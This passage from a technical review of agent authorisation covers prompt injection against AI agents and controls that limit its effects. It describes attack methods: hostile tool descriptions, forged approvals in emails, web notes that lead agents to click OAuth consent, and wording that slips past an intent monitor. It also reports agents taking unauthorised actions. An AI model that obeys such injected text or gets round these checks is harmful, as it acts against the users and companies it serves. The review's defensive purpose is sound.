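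**Tool descriptions.** An agent has to read a tool's description to use the tool, so a harmful instruction there reaches the model as guidance. *MCPGuard* (2025) points out that MCP has no way to check where a description came from, whether anyone has altered it or whether it is safe. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that publishers sign each description along with its version and required permissions. This would expose impostors and stop a publisher from quietly changing a tool after the company had approved it, but it wouldn't stop a publisher who put the harmful instruction in the first version. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that signed code has the same limitation, because the signature covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the program.

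The agent cards of the Agent2Agent protocol raise the same problem before an agent has chosen whom to work with. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, asked nine models to spot manipulation in 260 artificial cards. The best caught 92.3% of the harmful cards and the worst 25.8%. The company also cannot simply tell its agents to ignore instructions in such files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) examines "skills", files that teach an agent how to do a task. Skills consist of instructions by design, so there is no boundary between instructions and data to enforce.

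**Another authenticated agent.** Suppose a sub-agent reads the supplier's email while matching invoices and then tells the assistant to pay. Its certificate and signature are valid, but its message may just repeat the supplier's demand. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call such a sub-agent a "hijacked authorized agent". They study research supercomputers, where an agent with a scientist's full permissions may read files that other users have planted. Surapani and colleagues cite an experiment in which an injected instruction copied itself from agent to agent, although each agent was properly authenticated. A prudent assistant would trust another agent's message no more than the least trustworthy text that agent had read.

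Signing helps when an attacker impersonates someone. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a case in which someone took over an agent by changing a display name to impersonate its owner. A proper check of the sender would have prevented this. In another case, a person who didn't own the agent persuaded it to keep its rules in a document that outsiders could edit, and later edits led the agent to try to shut down other agents. Signed edits would have identified the editor, but to prevent the damage, software outside the model would also have had to reject the edits because this person didn't have permission to set rules.

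### Will better-trained models ignore such text?

Models have become more resistant to injection. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. If models improved until they never obeyed a stranger, the argument from valid credentials would lose much of its practical importance.

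A low failure rate isn't enough if an attacker can keep trying. In a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), each of three common strategies succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because some tasks resist an attack however often it is repeated. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, success would be almost certain within 25, but the measured rate after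 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A company therefore needs test results for its own kind of agent as well as for the model.

A newer model may also be easier to mislead. Louck and colleagues tested factual claims that misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 23.3% of trials, less than a third of the rate for its successor. One model from another company was misled in only 1.2% of trials, which suggests that training can help. But Louck and colleagues found that neither price nor vendor predicted which models would resist, so buyers have little basis for choosing one.

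Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that training against injection can backfire. They gave two models emails that falsely claimed the user had already authorised a reply, although the user had asked only for a summary. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails, while a version trained to resist injected instructions replied to 88.2%.

In another test, one model improved misleading emails over as many as 15 rounds. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The attacking model most often succeeded by forging an earlier message from the user. The best emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Newer models now exist and may do better on the same emails.

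The paper's theoretical argument applies to any model. Suppose an assistant receives an email saying that the head of finance has approved a payment, and it can't check whether this is true. It sees the same information whether the approval is real or an attacker invented it, so it must pay with the same probability, *q*, in both cases. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the legitimate payment with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates add up to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other.

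This holds only if the two situations look identical after every available check. If the assistant can look up the approval in the finance system, or ask Alice, it can tell them apart and the dilemma disappears. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't show that an indistinguishable pair always exists, which explains the "may" in their title. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

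Under the theorem, signing is useful but limited. A verified record of what Alice has said would expose a forged earlier message. It wouldn't help with a claim that an important client has been waiting since Monday, unless the company has a record to check it against.

### When the agent gives the consent

OAuth relies on the user's approval, but if the assistant operates a browser where Alice is already logged in, it can click the approval button itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could make an agent click it.

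The agents used an open-source browser framework with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained a two-sentence note. The note presented an access request as an unfinished step in the work and linked to the approval screen. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup, and a note gave an outside address where the service would send billing data. Neither note told the agent to ignore its task.

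Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, but they never attempted it in the 92 runs where harmless notes replaced the malicious ones. The approval screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", and one version included an instruction to review the request first, but neither stopped the agents.

Hossen then tried two defences, both based on the policy that only the user's task can authorise access. The first added this policy to the model's instructions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, which used conventional consent wording and labelled the note as untrusted, the model approved access in only 1 of 10. Testing only the labelled pages would have made the instruction look far more effective than it was.

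The second defence was a gate at the service. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives a list of exactly what the task authorises, such as a named application and account, or a particular address. It refuses any other request. In all 70 attack runs, the agents sent the unauthorised request and the gate rejected it. In 73 runs where the task named the action, the gate let it through. The models were as easy to mislead as before, but the text they read couldn't change the list.

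The gate also checked details, such as which account the user had authorised. In one test, the user authorised access to an archive account, but the page requested access to the main account. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the gate stopped it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all 8 runs and sent nothing. So models can sometimes detect such a mismatch themselves, but a company can't rely on them to do so.

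An approval obtained this way would undermine every credential that followed. Hossen's test service issued no tokens, but a real authorisation server would normally respond to the click by issuing a genuine token in Alice's name. Later services could verify every signature and step in the delegation chain without detecting the problem, because the bad approval came before the first signature. The detailed approval screens of Rich Authorization Requests would also fail, because they depend on Alice reading them.

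*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes making approval a credential that the agent can't produce, so that the decision stays with a person. It acknowledges that the agent may still influence what that person approves. Hossen's results show that this could easily happen, since the agent's final report listed approving the access request that the gate had rejected as a next step in 49 of 53 runs. Alice might then click the button on her own assistant's advice. The service should therefore tell her directly what it refused and why, instead of leaving that to the assistant.

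The perfect scores come from a small test under favourable conditions. Hossen ran the service, which had no login step and never asked for extra confirmation. Each scenario in the main test used a single note, and most combinations of model and condition had only 5 to 10 runs. On the labelled pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, but in none when the note was less direct and less prominent.

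The gate also had correct lists from the start. Simple software produced some by recognising two fixed forms of request, and Hossen wrote the others by hand. Ordinary requests are much less regular, and an error in the list would either block something Alice wanted or allow something she didn't. If she asks the assistant to complete whatever setup steps a guide contains, the list is empty, so the gate blocks every address, even a legitimate one, until she repeats the request with that address included.

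## Tying a permission to one task or transaction

Hossen's gate stopped every unauthorised approval because the service already had a list of exactly what the user's task allowed. Task binding applies the same idea to permissions in general. A task-bound permission covers one operation, with particular arguments, for a particular request. For a payment, it differs from an ordinary scope like this:

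| | Ordinary scope | Task-bound permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Pay an invoice | Pay an invoice |
| Invoice | Any | 118 |
| Amount | Up to 5,000 | 3,200 |
| Account | Any | The supplier's account, given in full |
| Number of payments | Any | One |
| Request | Any | Alice's request this morning |

An injected instruction can use the ordinary scope to pay up to 5,000 into any account, but with the task-bound permission it can trigger only the payment Alice requested.

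These details protect Alice only if they reach the service that acts on them. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system records this policy correctly but then issues a general permission to send mail. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to anyone. If *P* is the set of effects that the user approved and *E* is the set that the credentials and checks allow, the system needs *E* ⊆ *P*. Here *E* includes sending the summary to any recipient, so the condition fails even though every component did its own checks correctly.

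### Separating a misled model from a harmful effect

A limit at the service doesn't make a model any harder to mislead, so a fair test has to count bad decisions and harmful effects separately. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, does this with a method called paired replay:

1. An agent starts a legitimate task and reads content that contains an injected instruction.
2. The test records the agent's next request, with its action, resource and arguments.
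3. The test restores the environment and submits the identical request under each of four kinds of permission.
4. It records whether the service carried out the request each time.

Replaying one fixed request for each kind of permission ensures that differences in the results don't come from the model. If the model made a new decision each time, one service might receive a request to delete a file and another a harmless request to read it.

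One of the four permissions was a broad token with no limit on actions or resources. The other three all limited the agent to the actions and resources its task needed. Of these, one was a plain scoped token, one added DPoP, and one passed the decision to a separate policy program. Five small models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, ten times each:

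| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out with any scoped permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

With the broad token, harmful requests succeeded in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. The scoped services refused the same requests without refusing any legitimate ones. But 405 of the requests outside the task failed even with the broad token, so those failures can't be attributed to the scoped permissions.

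Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit should produce zeros. Each task's permissions were also written by hand, so the test does not show how a company would produce them for thousands of tasks. DPoP and the separate policy program stopped nothing that the plain scoped token had let through, as expected in a test without stolen tokens.

These permissions named an action and a resource but not the action's arguments, so they would have allowed a payment to the wrong account. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice.

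### How PAuth derives the arguments

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, present PAuth, a system that works out the permitted arguments from the user's own request. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account, provided that the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Rich Authorization Requests can't express this in advance, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. PAuth handles it as follows:

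1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model has no access to emails or web pages.
3. Ordinary code removes everything that doesn't affect the bank's own part of the task. The remainder is called a slice. Chase's slice describes a transfer to the user's Citi account of one quarter of the balance, if the balance exceeds 1,000.
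4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with 1,200 in a signed "envelope" that also records which operation produced the figure.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 and attaches the envelope.
6. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is over 1,000, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and compares the amount and recipient with the agent's request.

The program from step 2 only describes the expected calls, and neither bank runs it. If an injected instruction makes the agent request a transfer of 301, or one to a different recipient, Chase asks the user about that specific transfer.

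Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping, and on 634 calls altered to depart from those tasks. Some altered calls changed an amount or recipient, and others used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. When the tasks stated every detail, PAuth authorised all 100 without further questions. With the original wording, which was sometimes vague, it authorised 71. It referred all 634 altered calls to the user, which the paper counts as blocking them.

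The main runs used GPT-4.1 for the translation, and three other models also made no errors on parts of the benchmark. The average cost of translation ranged from 0.2 to 3.8 US cents per task, depending on the model.

The results show that the rules work when the request is clear and the translation is correct. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always lead to an unnecessary question, since a wrong rule would authorise a wrong call only if their details happened to match. That argument is weaker if the agent and the bank use similar models, because both might misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way, and the rule would then authorise the wrong call.

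PAuth also weakens privacy because every service involved in a task receives the full text of the request. The matching step compares arguments and conditions but does not count earlier calls, so a payment service should still keep its own record of paid invoices.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's payment protocol, AP2, uses signed documents called mandates. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types: a checkout mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular order, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for its login standards, announced in April that it would draw on AP2 for its own standards on agent payments.

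If the user is present, the merchant signs the final order, and a "trusted surface" (a screen run by ordinary code, without a language model) displays it for approval. The user then signs both mandates. The payment mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed order, so nobody can use the mandate to pay for a different order.

An agent can also buy something while its user is away:

1. The user signs "open" mandates, which set limits on the purchase and contain the agent's public key.
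2. The agent assembles an order that it believes meets the limits, and the merchant signs the order.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order.
4. The merchant checks the order against the open checkout mandate. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment against the open payment mandate.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can cover permitted merchants, a range of amounts, dates and the number of repeat payments. They can also set a total budget, which the company doing the checks enforces by adding up earlier payments.

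Under an open mandate, the agent chooses what to order, so the protection depends on how tight the limits are. A mandate for "any office supplies under 5,000" restricts the agent little more than an ordinary scope would.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, but it also relies on the agent to follow a rule. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection, because otherwise it could approve several orders under one mandate. A misled agent might break this rule, so the companies that check mandates should also record which ones they have accepted.

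### Single-use credentials and reserved limits

The Provable Authority protocol, from the identity company ChainIT, puts more of this responsibility outside the agent. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a system in which the agent can propose a payment but never holds the final authority to make it. Ordinary software handles each proposal:

1. It writes the payment in a fixed format and computes a hash, *d* = *H*(payer, payee, account, amount, currency, invoice, …). The full list includes the payment network and an expiry time, and any change to these details produces a different *d*.
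2. It checks the agent's current authority and the company's rules.
3. It reserves the amount against the agent's spending limit.
4. If the rules call for human approval, it shows the details to someone with authority over that payment, who approves *d*.
5. It issues a credential that works once, within seconds or minutes, for the payment with hash *d*. The credential also requires the agent's session key.
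6. The program that connects to the payment network recomputes *d* from the instruction it is about to send. If the values match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

Step 3 stops two simultaneous requests from spending the same money, as the payment service's counter does. The system also keeps the reservation while a person considers the payment.

If the connection fails after step 6, the company may not know whether the payment went through. Blackburn and colleagues require the system to find out before retrying. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents make such retries harder to recognise. A conventional program repeats the same request with the same identifier, but an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the payment or using another tool. This is another reason to record invoice numbers.

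The protocol lets an agent take some actions without human approval. In the paper's example, a procurement agent can pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A new payee, a changed account or a larger amount needs human approval, which covers only that payment and leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged.

This is a vendor's design, and the paper contains no test results. But the paper openly lists the remaining risks, including that an authorised person may be deceived about an invoice or its beneficiary.

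### Checking intent along a delegation chain

Exact details are easier to specify for a payment than for a job that passes through several agents. *SentinelAgent*, by Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, is a system for US government agencies that compares each delegated subtask with the purpose of the original request. A central service does this in three stages:

1. It searches the subtask's description for words that suggest an attack, such as "exfiltrate".
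2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the original purpose.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, but the description contains ordinary workflow words such as "verify" and no suspicious ones, the service overrides the model and lets the subtask through.

The service also restricts each agent to a list of permitted API calls and checks that the results are of permitted types. Patil tested these controls on 150 attacks and 366 harmless scenarios:

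| Control | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Intent check with a standard model | 13.3% |
| Intent check with a model trained on government examples | 88.3% |
| Permitted API calls | 86.7% |
| Permitted types of result | 13.3% |
| API calls and types of result together | 100% |
| All three controls | 100% |

None of these configurations raised a false alarm. But the fixed rules on API calls and results caught every attack alone, so adding the intent check did not increase the number caught. In a separate test with carefully reworded attacks, the intent check caught only 13%. An attacker could also exploit the override in stage 3, since a harmful subtask that includes the word "verify" and avoids the suspicious words would get past the model.

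A better model would help only up to a point. In one of Patil's examples, the same instruction to compile data on veterans for partner organisations could mean community support or selling the data to insurers. The model may also be judging a description written by an agent that has already obeyed an injected instruction, and that agent can make a harmful subtask sound routine.

A model's assessment of intent is therefore more useful for stopping an action than for allowing one. Alice loses some time if the model wrongly stops a payment, but if its approval could replace a missing permission, an attacker would need only a convincing description to get a payment through.

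### Labels that record where data came from

Data-flow controls track the source of each value, and an enforcement point checks that source before allowing the value to be used in a sensitive action. This avoids having to judge intent. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, apply this idea to agents.

Suppose the system marks data from the company's supplier register as trusted and data from outside email as untrusted. A value takes the label of its least trusted source, as in the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied. An account number from an email therefore remains untrusted even after the assistant reformats it. The payment tool can then require a trusted account number but accept an invoice date from any source.

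An ordinary agent mixes everything in one context, so such labels would block too much. Zhou and Zhang explain that CaMeL separates planning from data processing. Alice's request determines the plan, such as finding the invoice, reading the amount and paying it. A program called an interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks each value through it and applies the company's policies at every tool call. The email can supply values for the plan but can't add steps to it. FIDES tracks labels as the agent works, using trusted code around each tool to attach and update them. Its labels cover secrecy as well as trust, so they can also prevent payroll figures from reaching an outside address.

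Some tasks need a policy exception, such as one that lets the assistant use a delivery address from an email. Security engineers call this endorsement, and each endorsement gives outsiders some influence over a protected action.

Later systems extend the approach. LLMbda includes machine-checked proofs about how far changes in protected inputs can affect visible outputs, though only within its formal model. A multi-agent version of CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels. SPIDES labels parts of a web page and checks the labels before an agent types or clicks. According to Zhou and Zhang, such systems work only where they can still identify the source of the data. If an employee copies a number from an email into a trusted spreadsheet, the system treats the number as trusted too.

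Labels also don't limit the assistant to Alice's request. A rule that accepts any account in the supplier register would allow a payment to the wrong supplier. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish standing rules from task permissions: a company limit of 500 dollars doesn't entitle an agent to pay 499 when its user asked for 100. Standing rules and task permissions therefore work best together.

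### A genuine invoice with a new account number

Suppose the supplier sends a genuine invoice, number 118, for 3,200. An attacker then takes over the supplier's mailbox and writes that the company should pay into a new account. Alice asks the assistant to pay the invoice by bank transfer. The amount and supplier are correct, and she does want to pay. The answers below follow from how each control works, since none of the experiments above tested this email:

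| Control | Would it stop the payment? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions and resources | No | The task permits use of the payment service, whatever the account |
| PAuth | Yes, if Alice's request refers to the supplier register | The register has the right account |
| AP2 | The fraud falls outside its initial version | That version covers card-type payments |
| Provable Authority | It would hold the payment for human approval | The system knows the old account, and the approver checks the new one |
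| SentinelAgent | Probably not | The payment fits the request and uses a permitted API call |
| CaMeL or FIDES | Yes, if account numbers must come from a trusted source | The system labels the email as untrusted |

PAuth's result depends on how the request is worded. If Alice writes "pay invoice 118 to the account in our supplier register", the payment service checks for the account number from the register, in a signed envelope, and flags any other number. If she writes only "pay invoice 118", the service can't determine the account in advance and should ask her to approve it.

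PAuth encourages agents to avoid such questions by filling in missing details before the user signs. The assistant could take the attacker's account number from the email, add it to the request in highlighted text, and show Alice the result. If she signs without noticing, the payment service will enforce that number exactly. Sharma and colleagues assume that users carefully review every task, and in this case nothing else protects Alice.

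AP2 avoids the problem for card purchases. In its examples, a payment mandate identifies the merchant by an ID, a name and a website, so it contains no account number that an email could change. The payment companies must then link the merchant to the right account. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes direct bank transfers on the protocol's roadmap, and the problem will arise again once AP2 supports them.

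The protection in Provable Authority depends on when the account changes. If it changes after someone has approved the payment, the hash changes too and the approval no longer applies, even if the approver was inattentive. If the attacker's email arrives before the first approval, the hash contains the false account from the start. The system must then recognise that the account differs from the one it used before, and the approver must check the change properly.

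Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and a genuine notice may look the same as the attacker's, so the controls that stop the fraud would also stop the genuine change. Someone therefore has to confirm the new account, for example by calling the supplier on a number the company already had, and then update the register. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit the register, because an attacker could then inject an instruction that changes the account there first and requests a payment that passes every check.

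### Open-ended tasks and tired approvers

Task binding works best when the user knows the details in advance. But if Alice asks the assistant to "sort out this month's supplier invoices", she gives no invoice numbers, amounts or accounts. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising such work in stages. The assistant could first get permission only to read invoices, then return with a list of proposed payments for Alice to approve.

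The assistant may also be able to choose a plan that needs less access. Let *G* be the permissions it already has and *A*(*π*) the permissions that plan *π* requires. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, Zhou and Zhang would have it look for one where

*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*.

Matching invoices on the company's own computers might meet this condition, but sending them to an outside service might not. The assistant would ask for more permission only if no adequate plan was possible with the permissions it already had.

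Ambiguous requests also take up the user's time. The 29 tasks that PAuth couldn't fully authorise were ordinary requests, such as updating a rent payment without stating the new amount, and someone had to supply the missing details or answer a question. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem from authorisation, since a clear request can still lead to an overly broad OAuth token, but the two are hard for the user to separate.

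Asking the user to approve every call would be worse. In the PAuth benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Many of those calls contained intermediate results that the user had never seen. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can't check such a stream of requests and will switch on automatic approval. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how people behave or test whether someone reads one long task description more carefully than several short requests.

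Attention might fade if fraudulent requests are rare. Suppose Alice gets 20 payment requests a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. She would see a fraudulent request about once every 50 working days, after approving roughly 999 genuine ones. Checking each request for one minute would take her more than 16 hours per fraudulent request.

Approval is a better use of Alice's time when it is rare and concerns something she can check. Blackburn and colleagues reserve approval for exceptions such as a new payee, and argue that confirming every agent transaction would make delegation meaningless. For invoice 118, the payment service could show Alice the old and new account numbers side by side, with the date and source of the change. This warning should come from the service, not the assistant, as with Hossen's gate.

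## Static credentials and delegation chains in deployed systems

Limits on a task or a payment work only if some service enforces them, and many of the services that agents can call today don't even check who is calling. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched the internet for servers that offer tools through MCP. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, sent each address an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Their results, from May 2026, were:

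| How the server checks its callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server with no authentication runs its tools for anyone who connects. Most of the ones the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. But one, meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

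The percentages count servers, not users, so an abandoned demonstration counts as much as a busy commercial service. They also leave out servers behind company firewalls, which the search engines can't reach. The study has no separate category for exchanged tokens or delegation chains, so it doesn't show how many servers accept them.

Static keys and OAuth are about equally common, but they suit different situations. Zhou and colleagues note that static keys often appear where a server has one user or where an administrator sets up access by hand. Unlike static keys, OAuth gives users a standard way to log in, approve access and link their own accounts.

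### The 119 servers tested in depth

Zhou and colleagues then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. They narrowed 2,428 servers to 119 in four steps:

1. They kept the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself without an administrator. Registering by hand at each of the others would have taken too long.
2. They removed 387 duplicates and 32 servers that turned out to need no authentication.
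3. They set aside 573 servers that they couldn't test. Of these, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 had connection or other failures, and 50 didn't offer the registration they advertised.
4. They removed 7 servers that returned a result before any user had done anything.

Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in every one of the 119, and 325 flaws in all. These were the most common:

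| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets a new client register any return address | 114 |
| Accepts logins with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| Doesn't show users where their approval will be sent | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |

The return address is where the authorisation server sends the temporary code that a client exchanges for a token. If anyone can register any address, an attacker can register their own and send Alice a link to the real approval page. If she approves, the attacker receives the code and can exchange it for a token in her name.

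PKCE protects against stolen authorization codes. The client generates a secret at the start and reveals it only when it exchanges the code for a token, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. PKCE doesn't help against an attacker who registers a false client, because that attacker generates the secret.

The result for the 119 servers may not apply to every OAuth server for MCP, because the researchers chose servers that support dynamic registration, and 114 of them had a flaw in that feature. The 316 servers with strict company controls may be better protected, and the servers that use static keys had no comparable test. The researchers did not take over real accounts, but the problems were more than theoretical, since the study produced nine entries in CVE, the public register of known software vulnerabilities.

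In 81 of the 119 cases, the MCP server also logs in to another service for the user, such as a code host. It then holds a second token and must keep track of which user it belongs to. Zhou and colleagues cite separate research that found MCP servers commonly reuse a stored login regardless of who is calling. If a payroll server did this, it could answer Bob's request with the login stored for Alice. Giving Alice and Bob separate assistant processes wouldn't prevent the mistake, because it happens inside the server.

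### MCP's rules from 2024 to 2026

MCP began as a way to connect a model to tools on the same computer, where authentication seemed less pressing. Its authorisation rules have changed with each revision:

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for web connections; dynamic registration recommended |
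| 18 June 2025 | Each token tied to one named server, which must check this |
| 25 November 2025 | Published client descriptions preferred to dynamic registration |
| 28 July 2026 | Stricter checks on which authorisation server issued a reply or credential; dynamic registration deprecated |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that this pace helps explain the flaws, since many developers seem to have built only what they needed to make connections work. Their study came out before the July revision, so it doesn't show whether the latest rules have helped.

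The June 2025 change prevents a dishonest server from taking the token that Alice's assistant sent it and using it at the payment service. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the client to name the intended server whenever it asks for a token. A server must refuse a token meant for another server, and under the current rules it must not forward its callers' tokens.

Published client descriptions deal with the registration flaw. The client's identifier is a web address where its developer publishes a description that includes the permitted return addresses. An attacker can't add an address to a well-known client's description but can still publish a description for a new client, so the approval page must clearly show which client is requesting access. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) keeps dynamic registration for older authorisation servers, and its new policy keeps deprecated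 features for at least twelve months before they are removed.

The same revision requires a client to compare the authorisation server named in a reply with the one it contacted. It also forbids a client from reusing its credentials with a different authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says these rules make it less likely that one system will wrongly accept something issued for another.

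Authorisation as a whole is still optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), as it was in the 2025 version, so a server can follow the protocol and still admit everyone. Under the 2026 version, servers that run on the user's own machine should take credentials from their environment instead of using OAuth, and in practice these are often static keys. Remote clients send bearer tokens, so a thief can use a copied token until it expires or is revoked.

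The 2026 rules also let permissions grow during a task. If a server refuses a request because the token's scope is too narrow, the client asks for a new token that covers both its earlier scopes and the missing ones. Suppose the assistant first gets permission to read invoices and later needs to pay one. Its new token covers both, and the rules don't require it to give up either permission after the payment. This saves Alice from approving the same access twice, but it widens the token's scope, whereas attenuation would narrow it.

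These choices affect many systems. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month. Existing servers will get the new protections only when somebody updates them.

### What frameworks check before running a tool

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that handles the cycle of model replies and tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. The June audit examined whether each framework checks the details of a tool call, such as the amount and the account, before running it.

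All three frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic calls this choice of tools "capability gating", using "capability" more loosely than when it means a token that names one resource and permits access to it. The frameworks often check that an input has the right form, but a payment to an attacker still goes ahead because the attacker's account number also has the right form.

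Stripe's toolkit also relies on a restricted API key, which can limit the kinds of operation available. The model still supplies the amount and the customer. The audit covers only the public code, and Stripe's servers may make further checks.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap in LangChain with a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment system. LangChain's normal process made the change. ScopeGate, a gate between the model and the tools, blocked the identical call because the attacker's account wasn't on the operator's list.

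ScopeGate checks that the tool is on the permission list, that restricted inputs have approved values, that any amount is within its limit, and that the request carries an identifier to prevent accidental repeats. If any check fails, it rejects the call. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that read each rejection and tried again. It allowed 10 legitimate calls.

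The prepared attacks exposed a bug in an early version, which refused amounts above the limit but accepted the special value "not a number", because the comparison "greater than the limit" is false for that value. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the range. A company that writes its own enforcement point could easily make the same mistake.

ScopeGate also has gaps that matter for a shared assistant. Its published decision rule doesn't depend on who is asking, so the company would have to load a separate policy for each user. A single policy for Alice and Bob would have the same fault as the merged permission list. The limit applies to each payment separately, so ten payments of 4,900 would pass if each had its own identifier.

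Such a gate is most useful with low-cost models, which companies often choose for agents that handle many requests. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

### Eight requirements and four systems

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, published in August, start from a stricter assumption than most: an attacker fully controls what the model writes. The surrounding system must then do eight things:

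1. Trace each agent's authority back to a person's grant.
2. Let each delegation narrow authority but never widen it.
3. Tie each credential to one identified piece of running software.
4. Keep credentials short-lived.
5. Replace keys and secrets automatically.
6. Make withdrawals take effect promptly wherever a service checks permissions.
7. Keep a log that links privileged actions to their delegation chains and reveals tampering.
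8. Decide outside the model whether an action may go ahead.

They consider the eighth essential because a hijacked model that controls access can grant itself access. NIST's ten tenets are based on a similar view of guardrails.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared four systems with this list, using three methods:

| System | Method | Requirements met by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None |
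| CrewAI | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules | Read the specification | One fully, five partly |

The LangGraph result matches that of Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit. Agents built with LangGraph may still be protected, because developers can add their own checks, but neither audit counted how many do. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system. Products that supply this missing layer are beginning to appear, such as the platform that Jadhav (2026) describes in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*.

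MCP did better mainly because it uses OAuth, which provides short-lived tokens and checks them outside the model. But MCP has no rule that makes each agent pass on less authority than it received. The partial scores depend on judgement. In a second table comparing standards, Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP differently on replacing keys, withdrawing authority and keeping logs.

### The broker test

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower token at each delegation, ties the token to the receiving agent's identity, and checks every tool call. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it. The broker is about 160 lines of Python.

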